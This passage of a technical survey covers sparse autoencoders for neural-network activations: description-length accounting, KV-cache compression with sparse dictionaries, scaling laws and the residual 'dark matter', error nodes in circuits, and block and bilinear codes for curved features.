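Coding the indices of the 65 active latents as an unordered set helps more, lowering the SAE's code to about 1,100 bits and raising the saving to about 370 bits, or 7%.

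Encoding the index and value of one more active latent takes 21.6 bits. Under the rule, the latent must remove at least 3.8% of the remaining squared error to avoid making the total description longer. A latent that removes less may still be worth having for interpretability.

If the permitted error is larger than the SAE's own error, the residual is unnecessary and the rule no longer applies. At a permitted error of 20%, an ideal code without features takes 892 bits. An SAE that uses 1,405 bits to reach 7% error is more accurate than required, but the comparison doesn't count its extra accuracy, so a coarser SAE would be the right one to test.

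### Paying for the dictionary

The GPT-2 dictionary has 25,000 vectors of 768 numbers, which take about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number. If the SAE saves 68 bits per token, it takes about 2 million tokens to offset the dictionary's size. With the shorter support code, it takes about 360,000.

Over a billion tokens, the dictionary adds only 0.13 bits per token. But if the claim concerns the activations on a single text of 128 tokens, it adds about a million bits per token, unless the receiver already has the dictionary. Mencattini and colleagues assume that sender and receiver agree on the SAE in advance, and they do not count its parameters toward the rate. This is reasonable for one fixed dictionary that everyone can download, but less so when researchers compare dictionaries of different sizes, because a larger dictionary can shorten the codes while its extra parameters go uncounted.

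### Principal components as the baseline

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which makes them cheaper to describe without an SAE. Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, set out the standard method. The sender first rotates the data to its principal components. A component with variance σᵢ² then gets

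½ log₂(σᵢ²/λ) bits

if σᵢ² is above a cutoff λ, and none otherwise. Lowering λ makes the code longer and more accurate. With two components of variance 16 and 1 and a cutoff of 1, the first gets 2 bits and the second none, which leaves about 12% of the variance as error. If both components had a variance of 8.5, the same error would take 3.1 bits.

An SAE has to beat a principal-component code with the same error, and for GPT-2 that code may need far fewer than 1,473 bits. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single component holds 97% of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Sending that one component would leave an FVU of 3%, less than the 7% of the SAE with 65 active latents. The 7% probably comes from activations that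 were normalized or selected differently, so the two figures support the possibility of a much shorter code but should not be combined in one calculation.

The dominant component also inflates the saving in the break-even rule. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 3,072 latents, 64 of them active, on GPT-2, and these explained 99.6% of the variance. The rule gives a saving of about 3,060 bits for that figure. But the SAEs left about 14% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, and applying the rule separately to the first component and to the other 767 directions gives only about 1,100 bits. The SAE's code takes about 890 bits at 7 bits per value, which leaves a net saving of roughly 200 bits, though the other 767 directions are uneven as well.

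Delisle and Tan also compared their SAEs with principal components, using 64 coefficients for each. Of the variance outside the first component, a fixed set of 64 principal components left 54.5% unexplained, a set chosen separately for each activation left 36.2%, and the SAE left 14.1%. Recording which coefficients the SAE uses takes about 130 bits more than recording the second set of components, but under the break-even rule, 130 bits would lower an error of 36% only to 29%. The learned dictionary therefore captures structure that principal components miss. Neither baseline is a full principal-component code, though, which would spread its bits over many components and give most of them very few.

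### How much error to allow

All these totals depend on the permitted error and how we measure it. A few large directions can dominate squared error. In Alibaba's language model Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. These SAEs would meet a permitted error of 1% without any residual.

Measuring the increase in the model's loss, by contrast, weights each direction by its effect on predictions. But this increase is an average over a collection of text, so an error that matters on only a few tokens barely changes it.

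Two SAEs with equal squared error and equal sparsity can preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) measured how well simple linear predictors refitted to the reconstructions match those fitted to the original activations. Adding this measure to the training loss of SAEs for GPT-2 reduced the mismatch by about 11% on held-out predictors, with no change in reconstruction error. But in one test on Pythia, another language model, predictors that could use only a few latents did not improve.

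*Structuring Sparsity* sets the permitted error according to how it affects performance on tasks. The researchers rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear predictors trained on the original activations. They report fidelity as R², which is 1 − FVU. Image classification and segmentation (labeling the regions of an image) performed almost as well until R² fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to retain 95% of its accuracy. For 768 numbers with equal variance, an ideal code takes 892 bits at an R² of 0.8 and 1,276 bits at 0.9.

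These floors are more informative than an arbitrary percentage, but rounding errors are a poor substitute for an SAE's residual. Rounding disturbs all features a little, whereas an SAE may omit a rare feature. A task that depends on that feature would then fail even at an R² well above 0.8. People also chose these tasks for the final layer, so the results do not show how much error the network's own later layers would tolerate at an earlier point.

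### Sparse dictionaries as compressors

One practical reason to compress activations is to save memory. While a language model generates text, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in each attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between positions). These vectors make up the key-value cache, which can take up most of the memory used when the text is long.

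In *Lexico*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) compressed the cache with sparse dictionaries. They trained two dictionaries per layer on Wikipedia text, one for the keys and one for the values. Instead of an SAE's encoder, they used orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that repeatedly adds the dictionary vector that best matches the current residual and then refits all the coefficients. A code with s dictionary vectors takes 3s + 2 bytes, while the original 128 numbers take 256.

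On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 79.6% with its full cache and 75.1% with Lexico at 26% of the memory. KIVI, which rounds the cached numbers to two bits, scored 67.9% at about the same size. With more memory, KIVI scored higher than Lexico, with 78.2% for its four-bit version at 38% of the memory and 76.9% for Lexico at 37%. At 16% of the memory, Lexico's score fell to 51.7%.

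Lexico can also stop adding vectors once the error is small enough, up to a maximum of 32. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, this gave the following results for the same model, with Qasper (questions about research papers) and TriviaQA (general knowledge) as two of its eight tasks:

| Target error, as a share of squared length | Cache size | Average score | Qasper | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
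| Full cache | 100% | 50.3 | 22.5 | 91.7 |
| 4% | 51% | 49.6 | 20.0 | 91.6 |
| 9% | 41% | 48.9 | 16.5 | 91.3 |
| 16% | 31% | 47.7 | 16.1 | 90.8 |
| 25% | 23% | 44.3 | 12.4 | 88.6 |

As with DINOv3, the tolerable error depends on the task. At an error target of 9%, the model loses more than a quarter of its score on Qasper and almost nothing on TriviaQA.

Lexico's code is long for the squared error it achieves. With 32 vectors from a dictionary of 1,024, it left about 3% of the squared length and used 98 bytes, or 784 bits. By the formula in the break-even rule, an ideal code without a dictionary would need at most about 330 bits for the same error. Part of the gap comes from the storage format, which uses 16 bits for an index that needs 10. With the same dictionary size and sparsity, an SAE left about 4% and a dictionary of random vectors left only about 7%, so most of the reconstruction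 at this sparsity does not depend on learning anything about keys and values. Lexico does outperform two-bit rounding on GSM8K, but that is a comparison with one practical code, and an ideal code could be much shorter.

With 4,096 vectors each, the dictionaries take only about 67 megabytes in this setting, as much as the uncompressed cache for some 500 tokens, and all users of the model can share them. If a dictionary adapts to its input, however, the new vectors serve only that input and have to count toward its memory. When Kim and colleagues let Lexico add up to 1,024 vectors during generation, the GSM8K score rose from 72.9% to 77.4%, but the cache size also rose from 34% to 44%.

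Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FAD-KV*, avoid this growth by overwriting dictionary vectors that the current cache does not use. On one reasoning test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 14% with a fixed dictionary, 26% with a growing one and 21% with overwriting. Other combinations of model and test showed smaller gains or none. The compressed cache was roughly four to seven times smaller than the full cache. Encoding slowed the generation of a single text, but more texts fit into memory at once, so total output could still be higher. Some published compression ratios omit the dictionary. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) reports a fourfold reduction with 16 dictionary vectors per token, and a fifteenfold reduction with additional measures, counting only the memory that the model has to load anew at each step.

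A training objective can penalize dictionary size directly. In *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, Zhao, Tang and Li (2026) add a penalty on each dictionary vector's largest coefficient across the dataset, so a vector that no example uses adds no penalty. Together with the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity, this roughly corresponds to penalizing the residual, the code and the dictionary. On small image patches, their method used 19 dictionary vectors and reached a slightly lower error than an SAE that used 61. They also compressed the vectors that a vision encoder passes to the language model LLaVA-1.5 to an eighth of their original size, which lowered accuracy on a standard visual question-answering test from 78.5% to 76.9%. Half-precision storage accounts for a factor of two in that compression, and the sparse code for the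 remaining factor of four.

Principal-component codes have done at least as well on key-value caches. Laus and colleagues allocate bits according to the error in the attention head's output instead of the error in the cache, since coarsely rounding a token that receives little attention has little effect on the output. They report almost unchanged accuracy at about 5.8 times compression. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (Staniszewski and Łańcucki, 2025) combines principal components, variable precision and a standard lossless compressor. At 18 to 22 times compression, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9% on GSM8K, compared with 56.8% with the full cache. The method leaves the first 4 and last 128 tokens uncompressed, and the components it stores for a 70-billion-parameter model take up 2.4% of the model's size.

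This is far beyond Lexico's ratios, but the tests differ, and Staniszewski and Łańcucki did not use Lexico as a baseline. Their code also exploits similarities between heads and layers, whereas Lexico encodes each head's vectors separately. Some of the difference may therefore come from compressing heads and layers together rather than from an advantage of principal components over sparse dictionaries.

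## What the residual contains

The number of bits a residual takes depends mainly on its size, but whether researchers can eliminate it depends on what it contains. It may be random noise, or features that the SAE has not learned but a wider dictionary could capture. It may be structure that no sum of a few dictionary vectors can express, which would require a different kind of description. Part of it may also arise because the SAE incorrectly estimates the strength of features it has learned. All four possibilities concern activations, not weights or input-output behavior.

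### A scaling law with a floor

If the residual consisted only of unlearned features, it should keep shrinking as the dictionary grows. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured how far it shrinks. They trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. For an SAE with n latents, of which k are active, they fitted

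FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term is a power law in n. At 128 active latents, each doubling of the dictionary lowers it by 14%. The second term does not depend on n, so it acts as a floor. The formula gives these values for the FVU:

| Active latents | 131,000 latents | 16.8 million latents | 1 trillion latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
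| 32 | 42% | 30% | 22% | 20% |
| 128 | 34% | 23% | 18% | 18% |

With 128 active latents out of 16.8 million, the floor makes up about three-quarters of the error. Each doubling of k, the number of active latents, lowers the floor by only 6%. The formula holds only while k is small compared with the number of dimensions. The column for a trillion latents is an extrapolation far beyond the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained.

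They had not expected a floor on the error, because an SAE with one latent for every possible activation would have no error. The formula must therefore fail at some enormous width. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured may be pure noise.

They trained SAEs on random vectors of 768 numbers to see how noise would behave. The error fell in proportion to n^−0.04, where n is the number of latents, compared with about n^−0.26 for GPT-2 activations of similar size. At those rates, halving the error takes 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 but 34 million times as many for noise. Error from noise in GPT-4's activations would therefore look irreducible in any feasible experiment. But so would error from any other component that SAEs learn very slowly, so the test cannot show that the activations contain noise.

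The floor also appears outside GPT-4. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted similar laws to 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers every layer of Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Only six of the 68 layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate a floor. At three of these, in the smaller model, the exponents for dictionary size ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 when the formula had no floor, and from 0.38 to 0.40 when it had one. The layers therefore seem to differ mainly in how much error remains however wide the dictionary is, and much less in how fast the rest declines. However, Gemma Scope's widest SAEs had the least training relative to their size, so some of the apparent floor may be due to unfinished training.

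### The effect on predictions

An FVU of 23% does not measure how much the missing variance matters to the model. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the increase in loss from using its reconstruction with the increase from setting the activations to zero. Setting them to zero ruins the predictions, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

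OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, a summary of this work, suggests that mapping all the concepts in such a model may require billions or trillions of features. Under the fitted law, the error floor would remain even with that many latents.

Gao and colleagues found that the loss penalty in GPT-2 grew from layer to layer, even in the final layers, where the squared error fell. Activations at the first position of a text were unusually easy to reconstruct, but in most layers, replacing them with their reconstructions did more harm than replacing others. These activation vectors are more than ten times as long as the rest, and computation at later positions appears to depend on them.

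### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the residual itself in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. Their "dark matter" is the variance that SAEs leave unexplained. They examined 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma SAEs came from Gemma Scope and use the JumpReLU rule, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The Llama SAEs came from a similar collection, Llama Scope, and use TopK.

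The data were about 247,000 activations from 300 passages of text. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 positions of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct. They then fitted two linear predictors, or probes, on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the rest. Writing e for the residual, the probes are

‖e‖² ≈ a · x

e ≈ Bx

where a is a vector and B is a matrix. (Both probes also have a constant offset.) The first predicts only how large the residual is, while the second predicts the whole vector.

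Engels and colleagues report that the first probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the residual's size, although their layer-by-layer results fall below that range in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation's length, did much worse in most layers. The residual vector was harder to predict, with an R² between 15% and 72%, which the paper's abstract summarizes as "about half". The R² was lower for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents.

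The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but the second probe seems to have done more than correct for this shrinkage. If it had only corrected the length, its prediction would point in nearly the same direction as the activation. The cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

Two simple cases show why linear predictability might indicate what a residual contains. Suppose an SAE lacks one feature, whose direction is perpendicular to all the others. The residual is then the activation's projection onto that direction, so a linear map from the activation predicts it perfectly. Now suppose the SAE has the feature, with strengths distributed evenly between 0 and 2, but its threshold sets the latent to zero when the strength is below 1. The residual equals the feature's strength below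 1 and is zero above it. The best linear fit to the feature's strength explains only 20% of the residual's variance.

Engels and colleagues accordingly split the residual into a linear error, Bx, and a nonlinear error, e − Bx. They define the nonlinear FVU as the share of the activation's variance that remains unexplained after adding the linear error to the reconstruction:

nonlinear FVU = 1 − R² of (x̂ + Bx) as a prediction of x

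For instance, if an SAE has an FVU of 24% and the probe explains half of the residual, the nonlinear FVU is about 12%.

In the middle layers studied most closely (layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model), the nonlinear FVU stayed nearly constant as the dictionary widened at a fixed L0, while the linear error shrank. The same pattern appeared on individual tokens, and wide SAEs struggled with mostly the same tokens as narrow ones. In several other layers, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, but there were too few SAEs to be sure. The caution about undertrained wide SAEs applies here too, because undertraining could make an error look constant when further training would reduce it.

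To explain the pattern, Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, which may be noise or anything else that a few directions cannot capture. The residual then has three sources:

e = unlearned features + dense component + errors introduced by the SAE

They suggest that the linear error consists mostly of the first two and the nonlinear error mostly of the third. On this account, error can be linearly predictable without containing features, because noise confined to its own directions is also a linear function of the activation. When they extrapolated the trends for layer 20, the total error leveled off above the nonlinear error. Some linear error would therefore remain however wide the autoencoder was, as expected if the error has a dense component.

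They checked this model on artificial data with known contents. They treated one SAE's reconstructions as new activations, then deleted dictionary entries to imitate unlearned features and added noise to imitate the dense component and the introduced errors. Their estimates of the dense component and the introduced errors correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, even without added noise. It therefore depends on activations resembling an SAE's reconstructions, and that resemblance is part of what the model is supposed to explain.

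### Differences between the two parts

If the linear error consists largely of unlearned features, a new SAE trained on it should be able to learn them. Engels and colleagues took a Gemma 2 9B SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each error. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. A language model then wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict where the latent would be active. These predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for the latents learned from the linear error.

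Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. An SAE explains 41% of the nonlinear error, so this error contains considerable sparse structure, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is nearly all unstructured mistakes.

The first probe showed a clearer difference between the linear and nonlinear error. It predicted the squared length of the activations themselves almost perfectly, and that of the linear error better than that of the nonlinear error. A linear probe can predict squared length exactly for a sum of perpendicular features that are either absent or present at a fixed strength, because each feature that is present adds a fixed amount to both the squared length and the probe's output.

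Both parts affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues added each in turn to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost predictive performance returned. Each restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have restored slightly more.

They also tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. The first kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a good set of latents separately for each activation. This lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. If the nonlinear error came from an encoder that picks the wrong latents or strengths, a better search should have reduced it. The error may instead come from the dictionary vectors, or it may not be a mistake by the SAE.

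An activation at layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's activation and the outputs of two components. In their other attempt, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error from SAE reconstructions of these three parts. The reconstructions predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the whole residual. The reconstruction at layer 20 itself predicted half of the nonlinear error, but they warn that this figure is misleading because the error is defined partly in terms of that reconstruction.

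### Are the errors unusually harmful?

Removing the residual harms predictions much more than a random change of the same size does, which would not be expected if the residual were noise. Engels and colleagues recount that Wes Gurnee found this in 2024 and called the errors pathological. Gurnee compared the reconstruction with random points at the same distance from the original activation. Substituting the reconstruction increased the loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as substituting a random point, depending on the layer.

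Stefan Heimersheim used a different baseline in two follow-up studies, the first with Jake Mendel and the second with Daniel Lee. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the researchers moved an activation along the difference between two randomly chosen real activations instead of in a random direction. SAE errors were no longer unusually harmful compared with this baseline.

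The reply changes how to interpret the harm, but the harm is just as large. An SAE error affects the model about as much as an equally large step in a direction along which activations naturally vary. That counts against the simplest version of the noise hypothesis, because noise of equal strength in all directions would have matched Gurnee's baseline. The error could still be noise concentrated in the directions where activations vary most.

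### Error nodes in circuits

Researchers also have to deal with the residual when they trace circuits, the chains of features that lead to a model's output. Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs show such chains for a single prompt. To draw them, Anthropic replaces parts of the model with sparse dictionaries, which changes the output. It then adds an error node wherever a dictionary leaves a residual, so that the graph reproduces the original output exactly. Researchers can measure an error node's influence on the rest of the graph, but they have no label for the node. On complex or unusual prompts, error nodes often account for a substantial share of the influence.

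A standard example of a circuit is the one for subject-verb agreement. After "The girls that the assistants hate", Gemma 2 2B should continue with "go", not "goes". Researchers keep the nodes that most affect this choice, replace all others with their average values, and measure how much of the model's preference for the correct form remains. This score drops much further if they also remove the error nodes for the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) than if they remove the error nodes for the outputs of individual components.

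Average scores can make such a circuit look more complete than it is. In one replication, a circuit of about 1,000 nodes preserved 83% of the preference on average, but prompts on which the model had no clear preference distorted this figure. The model had a clear preference on 16,433 of the 50,538 prompts, and the average on those was 53%. The circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the others.

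The error nodes might hold intermediate steps of the computation that the SAEs miss. Alternatively, a reconstruction without its error may be so unlike a normal activation that later layers malfunction. When researchers replace only the error nodes with their values from a matching sentence that requires the other verb form, the model shifts toward that form. This favors the first explanation because it suggests that the errors carry information about the particular sentence, though later layers may malfunction as well. Splitting the errors into linear and nonlinear parts could help separate the two explanations.

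### Traces of fine-tuning documents

Researchers can also look for information in the residual by studying fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of documents. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) uses membership inference, the attempt to determine from a model's behavior or activations whether a document was in its training data. The paper splits each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the residual, and trains a detector on each.

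In controlled experiments on Pythia models, detection was weaker from the reconstruction than from the full activation, and the residual contained much of the lost signal. Detection was also better from the residual than from the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, across six architecture families. Differences in document length, activation size or word choice did not explain the result.

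A residual of pure noise could not be used to identify documents in this way. But membership is a yes-or-no property, so a small amount of information may be enough to detect it, and the rest of the residual could still be noise. The result fits well with the idea that the residual contains features the SAE did not learn, since learning a feature that occurs in only a few documents does little to reduce the training loss. Privacy and safety methods that suppress unwanted behavior by editing latents may therefore leave evidence of the training data in the residual.

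### Residuals in recent models

Large residuals are not confined to the models of 2024. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained TopK SAEs on vectors from 30 language, vision and embedding models. The data came from COCO, a collection of images with captions. With 8,192 latents, some of the residual sizes were:

| Model | Input | 32 active | 64 active | 128 active |
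|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | captions | 0.280 | 0.242 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3 4B | captions | 0.286 | 0.248 | 0.221 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | captions | 0.273 | 0.233 | 0.206 |
| Nomic Embed 1.5 | captions | 0.167 | 0.144 | 0.118 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | images | 0.369 | 0.320 | 0.272 |
| DINOv2 large | images | 0.395 | 0.360 | 0.322 |

These numbers may not be FVUs. Bangachev and colleagues scale every vector to length one, so 0.280 corresponds to about 8% of the squared length if it is the residual's length, and to 28% if it is the residual's squared length. Comparisons within the table are safer. The three language models have very similar residuals, and the image models have larger ones. Quadrupling the number of active latents lowers the residual by only about a fifth to a quarter for most of these models.

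Bangachev and colleagues consider the residuals small and take this as support for the assumption that each input has few features. But captions of everyday scenes are a narrow kind of text, and SAEs for general text may well leave larger residuals at the same dictionary size.

### What wider dictionaries would reveal

As dictionaries grow, the error should change differently for each of the four possible contents of the residual. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out the simplest case for unlearned features, where each feature is either present or absent and the i-th most common one occurs with probability proportional to i^−(1+α). The best SAE with N latents then learns the N most common features, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to N^−α, with no floor. The shrinking linear error in Gemma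 fits this case. If larger language models have more features, this case also fits another finding by Gao and colleagues, that larger models need larger SAEs to reach the same error.

If the residual is noise, adding latents should barely reduce the error, and the new latents should have no sensible interpretation. Bangachev and colleagues offer indirect evidence that activations contain some noise. They found that different models represent common words more similarly than rare ones, and that the disagreement grows roughly with one over the square root of a word's frequency, as errors from limited training data would. If such noise dominates the residual, the residual should be largest on rare words. But an SAE would also learn features specific to rare words last, so a larger residual on those words would not by itself show that the residual is noise.

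A falling error could be misleading if some features vary along a curve or surface, which a sparse sum cannot express. An SAE can then keep lowering its error by covering the same feature with more and more latents, while finding little that is new. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because a single feature of this kind took up most of the latents. They do not know whether real SAEs are in this situation, because nobody knows how common the true features are or what shapes they have.

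Errors that the SAE introduces should stay roughly constant as the dictionary widens and should shrink with better training or a better encoder. The nonlinear error in Gemma's middle layers does stay roughly constant, but encoding with gradient pursuit barely reduced it. Testing whether better training reduces it would require SAEs of many widths, all trained until they stop improving, which Gemma Scope does not provide.

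## Whether another vocabulary is shorter, and whether any is unique

SAEs describe activations in terms of single directions. For features that vary along a curve or a surface, another vocabulary might need fewer bits. Several vocabularies might also give about equally short descriptions, in which case a short description in one of them would be weak evidence that the network works in those terms.

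### Curves and single directions

Suppose a network represents the orientation of an edge as a point on a circle of radius 1. An SAE with four latents, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point exactly, but most points need two active latents. The SAE can instead space its latents evenly around the circle and use only the one nearest each point, which researchers call tiling. The average squared error is then 18% with four latents, 5% with eight, 1.3% with 16 and 0.3% with 32. A tight limit on the number of active latents favors tiling, and the simulation by Michaud and colleagues showed an extreme case of this.

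Tiling a circle with 32 latents does not necessarily lengthen the code. Naming one of the latents takes 5 bits, but those bits also give the angle to within about 6 degrees. Tiling does make the dictionary larger than necessary, since it uses 32 vectors for a two-dimensional shape. It also makes the latents harder to interpret, because none of them represents the whole circle, and a reader may mistake one variable for 32 separate features.

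### Blocks of directions

A block code groups the dictionary vectors into G blocks of b vectors each. Each block is active or inactive as a whole, and an active block can use all b of its coordinates, which can be positive or negative. One block of two vectors is enough for the circle. The block's label shows that the feature is present, and the two coordinates give the position on the circle.

If k blocks are active, the receiver needs only their labels. An SAE that used the same vectors one by one would have to name every one of them:

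support with blocks = log₂ C(G, k)

support without blocks = log₂ C(Gb, kb)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. With 1,000 blocks of three vectors and eight active blocks, the support takes 64 bits. Choosing 24 vectors out of 3,000 takes 198. Both codes then send 24 coordinates, so the blocks save 134 bits if the errors are equal. In general they are not, because an SAE can pick any 24 vectors and a block code cannot.

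*Structuring Sparsity* derives the block code from a probability model. Each block is inactive with probability 1 − π, and otherwise its coordinates fall uniformly within a b-dimensional ball of radius R. Gaussian noise of variance σ² makes up the rest of the activation. The most probable code is then the one that minimizes

½ × squared error + λ × number of active blocks

with λ = σ² ln((1 − π)/π × volume of the ball)

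A block is worth activating only if it lowers the squared error by more than 2λ. Since the volume grows as R^b, larger blocks generally have to remove more error.

The researchers first tested block codes on artificial data with 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half of the features were lines, half were curved shapes such as circles and spheres, and four were present at a time. On average, a single block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of the feature it matched best. The SAE recovered 53%, even though it could use as many latents in the scoring as the feature had dimensions. The data were built to satisfy the block code's assumptions, so the test shows that training works but doesn't show that real networks have such features.

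### Block codes for a vision model

The researchers trained three kinds of block code for the vision model DINOv3. The plain version learns an encoder and keeps the k blocks with the largest values. The Grassmannian version requires the vectors within a block to be perpendicular and uses the same vectors for encoding and decoding. The group lasso version shrinks every block toward zero and penalizes the sum of their lengths. With b = 1, each reduces to an SAE whose latents can be negative.

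Under the four-part code with a permitted error of 20%, the Grassmannian version took fewer bits with larger blocks than with single directions (b = 1) at every dictionary width and sparsity tested. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions, and the best size fell as the dictionary widened. The paper reports a similar advantage for the other two versions and for other permitted errors, but the best block size for the plain version ranged from one to three, so single directions were sometimes the shortest choice. Description length changed little near the best block size, and the researchers trust the overall trend more than any particular block size.

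These comparisons hold the number of blocks fixed, not the number of vectors. A code with 8,192 blocks of four has four times as many vectors as an SAE with 8,192 latents, and four times as many active coordinates. Its dictionary also takes about four times as many bits. A fairer comparison would give both codes the same totals, as in these three configurations, whose sizes all lie on the researchers' grid:

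| Blocks | Vectors per block | Active blocks | Total vectors | Active coordinates | Bits for the support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 32 | 32,768 | 32 | 362 |
| 16,384 | 2 | 16 | 32,768 | 32 | 180 |
| 8,192 | 4 | 8 | 32,768 | 32 | 89 |

Blocks of four save 274 bits here. By the break-even rule, the SAE could make up for this only if combining vectors freely left it with about 39% less error than the block code. The paper does not report that comparison, but it does report that the blocks' advantage in reconstruction shrinks as the dictionary widens, so the extra vectors may account for part of that advantage. Blocks plausibly have an advantage at equal total size because their saving on the support is large, but the published results do not establish it.

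Most of the variation in a typical feature's block lies in about three dimensions, but the block may also use many weaker ones. The average stable rank, which compares a block's total variation with the variation along its strongest direction, leveled off near three even when blocks had 16 dimensions available. The effective rank, which uses the entropy of the variation across directions, was roughly 10 out of 16 for the plain and Grassmannian versions.

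### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Researchers had already closely studied the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Each of these early neurons responds to curves within a narrow range of orientations. SAEs trained on the same layer fill most of the gaps between those ranges, but still use a separate latent for each range. A single 16-dimensional Grassmannian block was active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole family of curves as one connected shape.

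That shape is more complicated than a circle. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traces a closed loop, which the researchers split into waves. The wave that repeats once per turn accounted for 59% of the variation, the one that repeats twice for 18%, and the one that repeats three times for 12%. When they gave the same block a pure circle with added noise, the two higher waves each accounted for only 0.04%, so the block did not create them. The wave that repeats twice is the same for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, which may explain why some curve neurons respond to both. Each wave spans a plane, so the three together occupy six dimensions.

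This is good evidence that many SAE latents encoded a single variable. But it covers only simple visual features, and the researchers suspect that applying block codes directly to language or video would again assume the wrong geometry.

### Quadratic latents

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, looked for curved features in language models with latents that are quadratic functions of the activation. The simplest such latent has the value (w · x)², which is large when the activation lies far out along w in either direction. Sums and differences of these squares can pick out ellipsoids and other curved regions. For a circle in the plane of two perpendicular unit vectors w₁ and w₂, the sum

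(w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)²

is the same at every point, so one latent can detect the circle whatever the angle. It does not reveal the angle, which a block's coordinates do.

A bilinear autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of coordinates instead of the activation itself. An activation of 768 numbers has 295,296 different products. Since x and −x have the same products, the code loses the activation's overall sign. Latents that combined several squares reconstructed the products of language-model activations better than latents with a single square did, which suggests that features with several dimensions are common in language too. This result can't be compared directly with an SAE's in bits, because an error in products is not an FVU. Dooms and colleagues propose description length as the natural measure for comparing latents of different complexity.

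### Neurons as a ready-made vocabulary

All of these methods need a learned dictionary, but a description in terms of the network's neurons does not, because anyone who has the weights already has the neurons. In a transformer, these neurons are the hidden units of each layer's MLP block, which processes every position separately. Each neuron computes one number and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream.

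Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons by 2023. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 on Anthropic's 14-point rubric that year, and that an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The usual explanation was superposition, which would make the grouping of concepts in a neuron largely arbitrary.

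Cammarata disputes this in an essay, estimating that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron, taken separately) in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2% to 4%. Responses that seem unrelated often have a common history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

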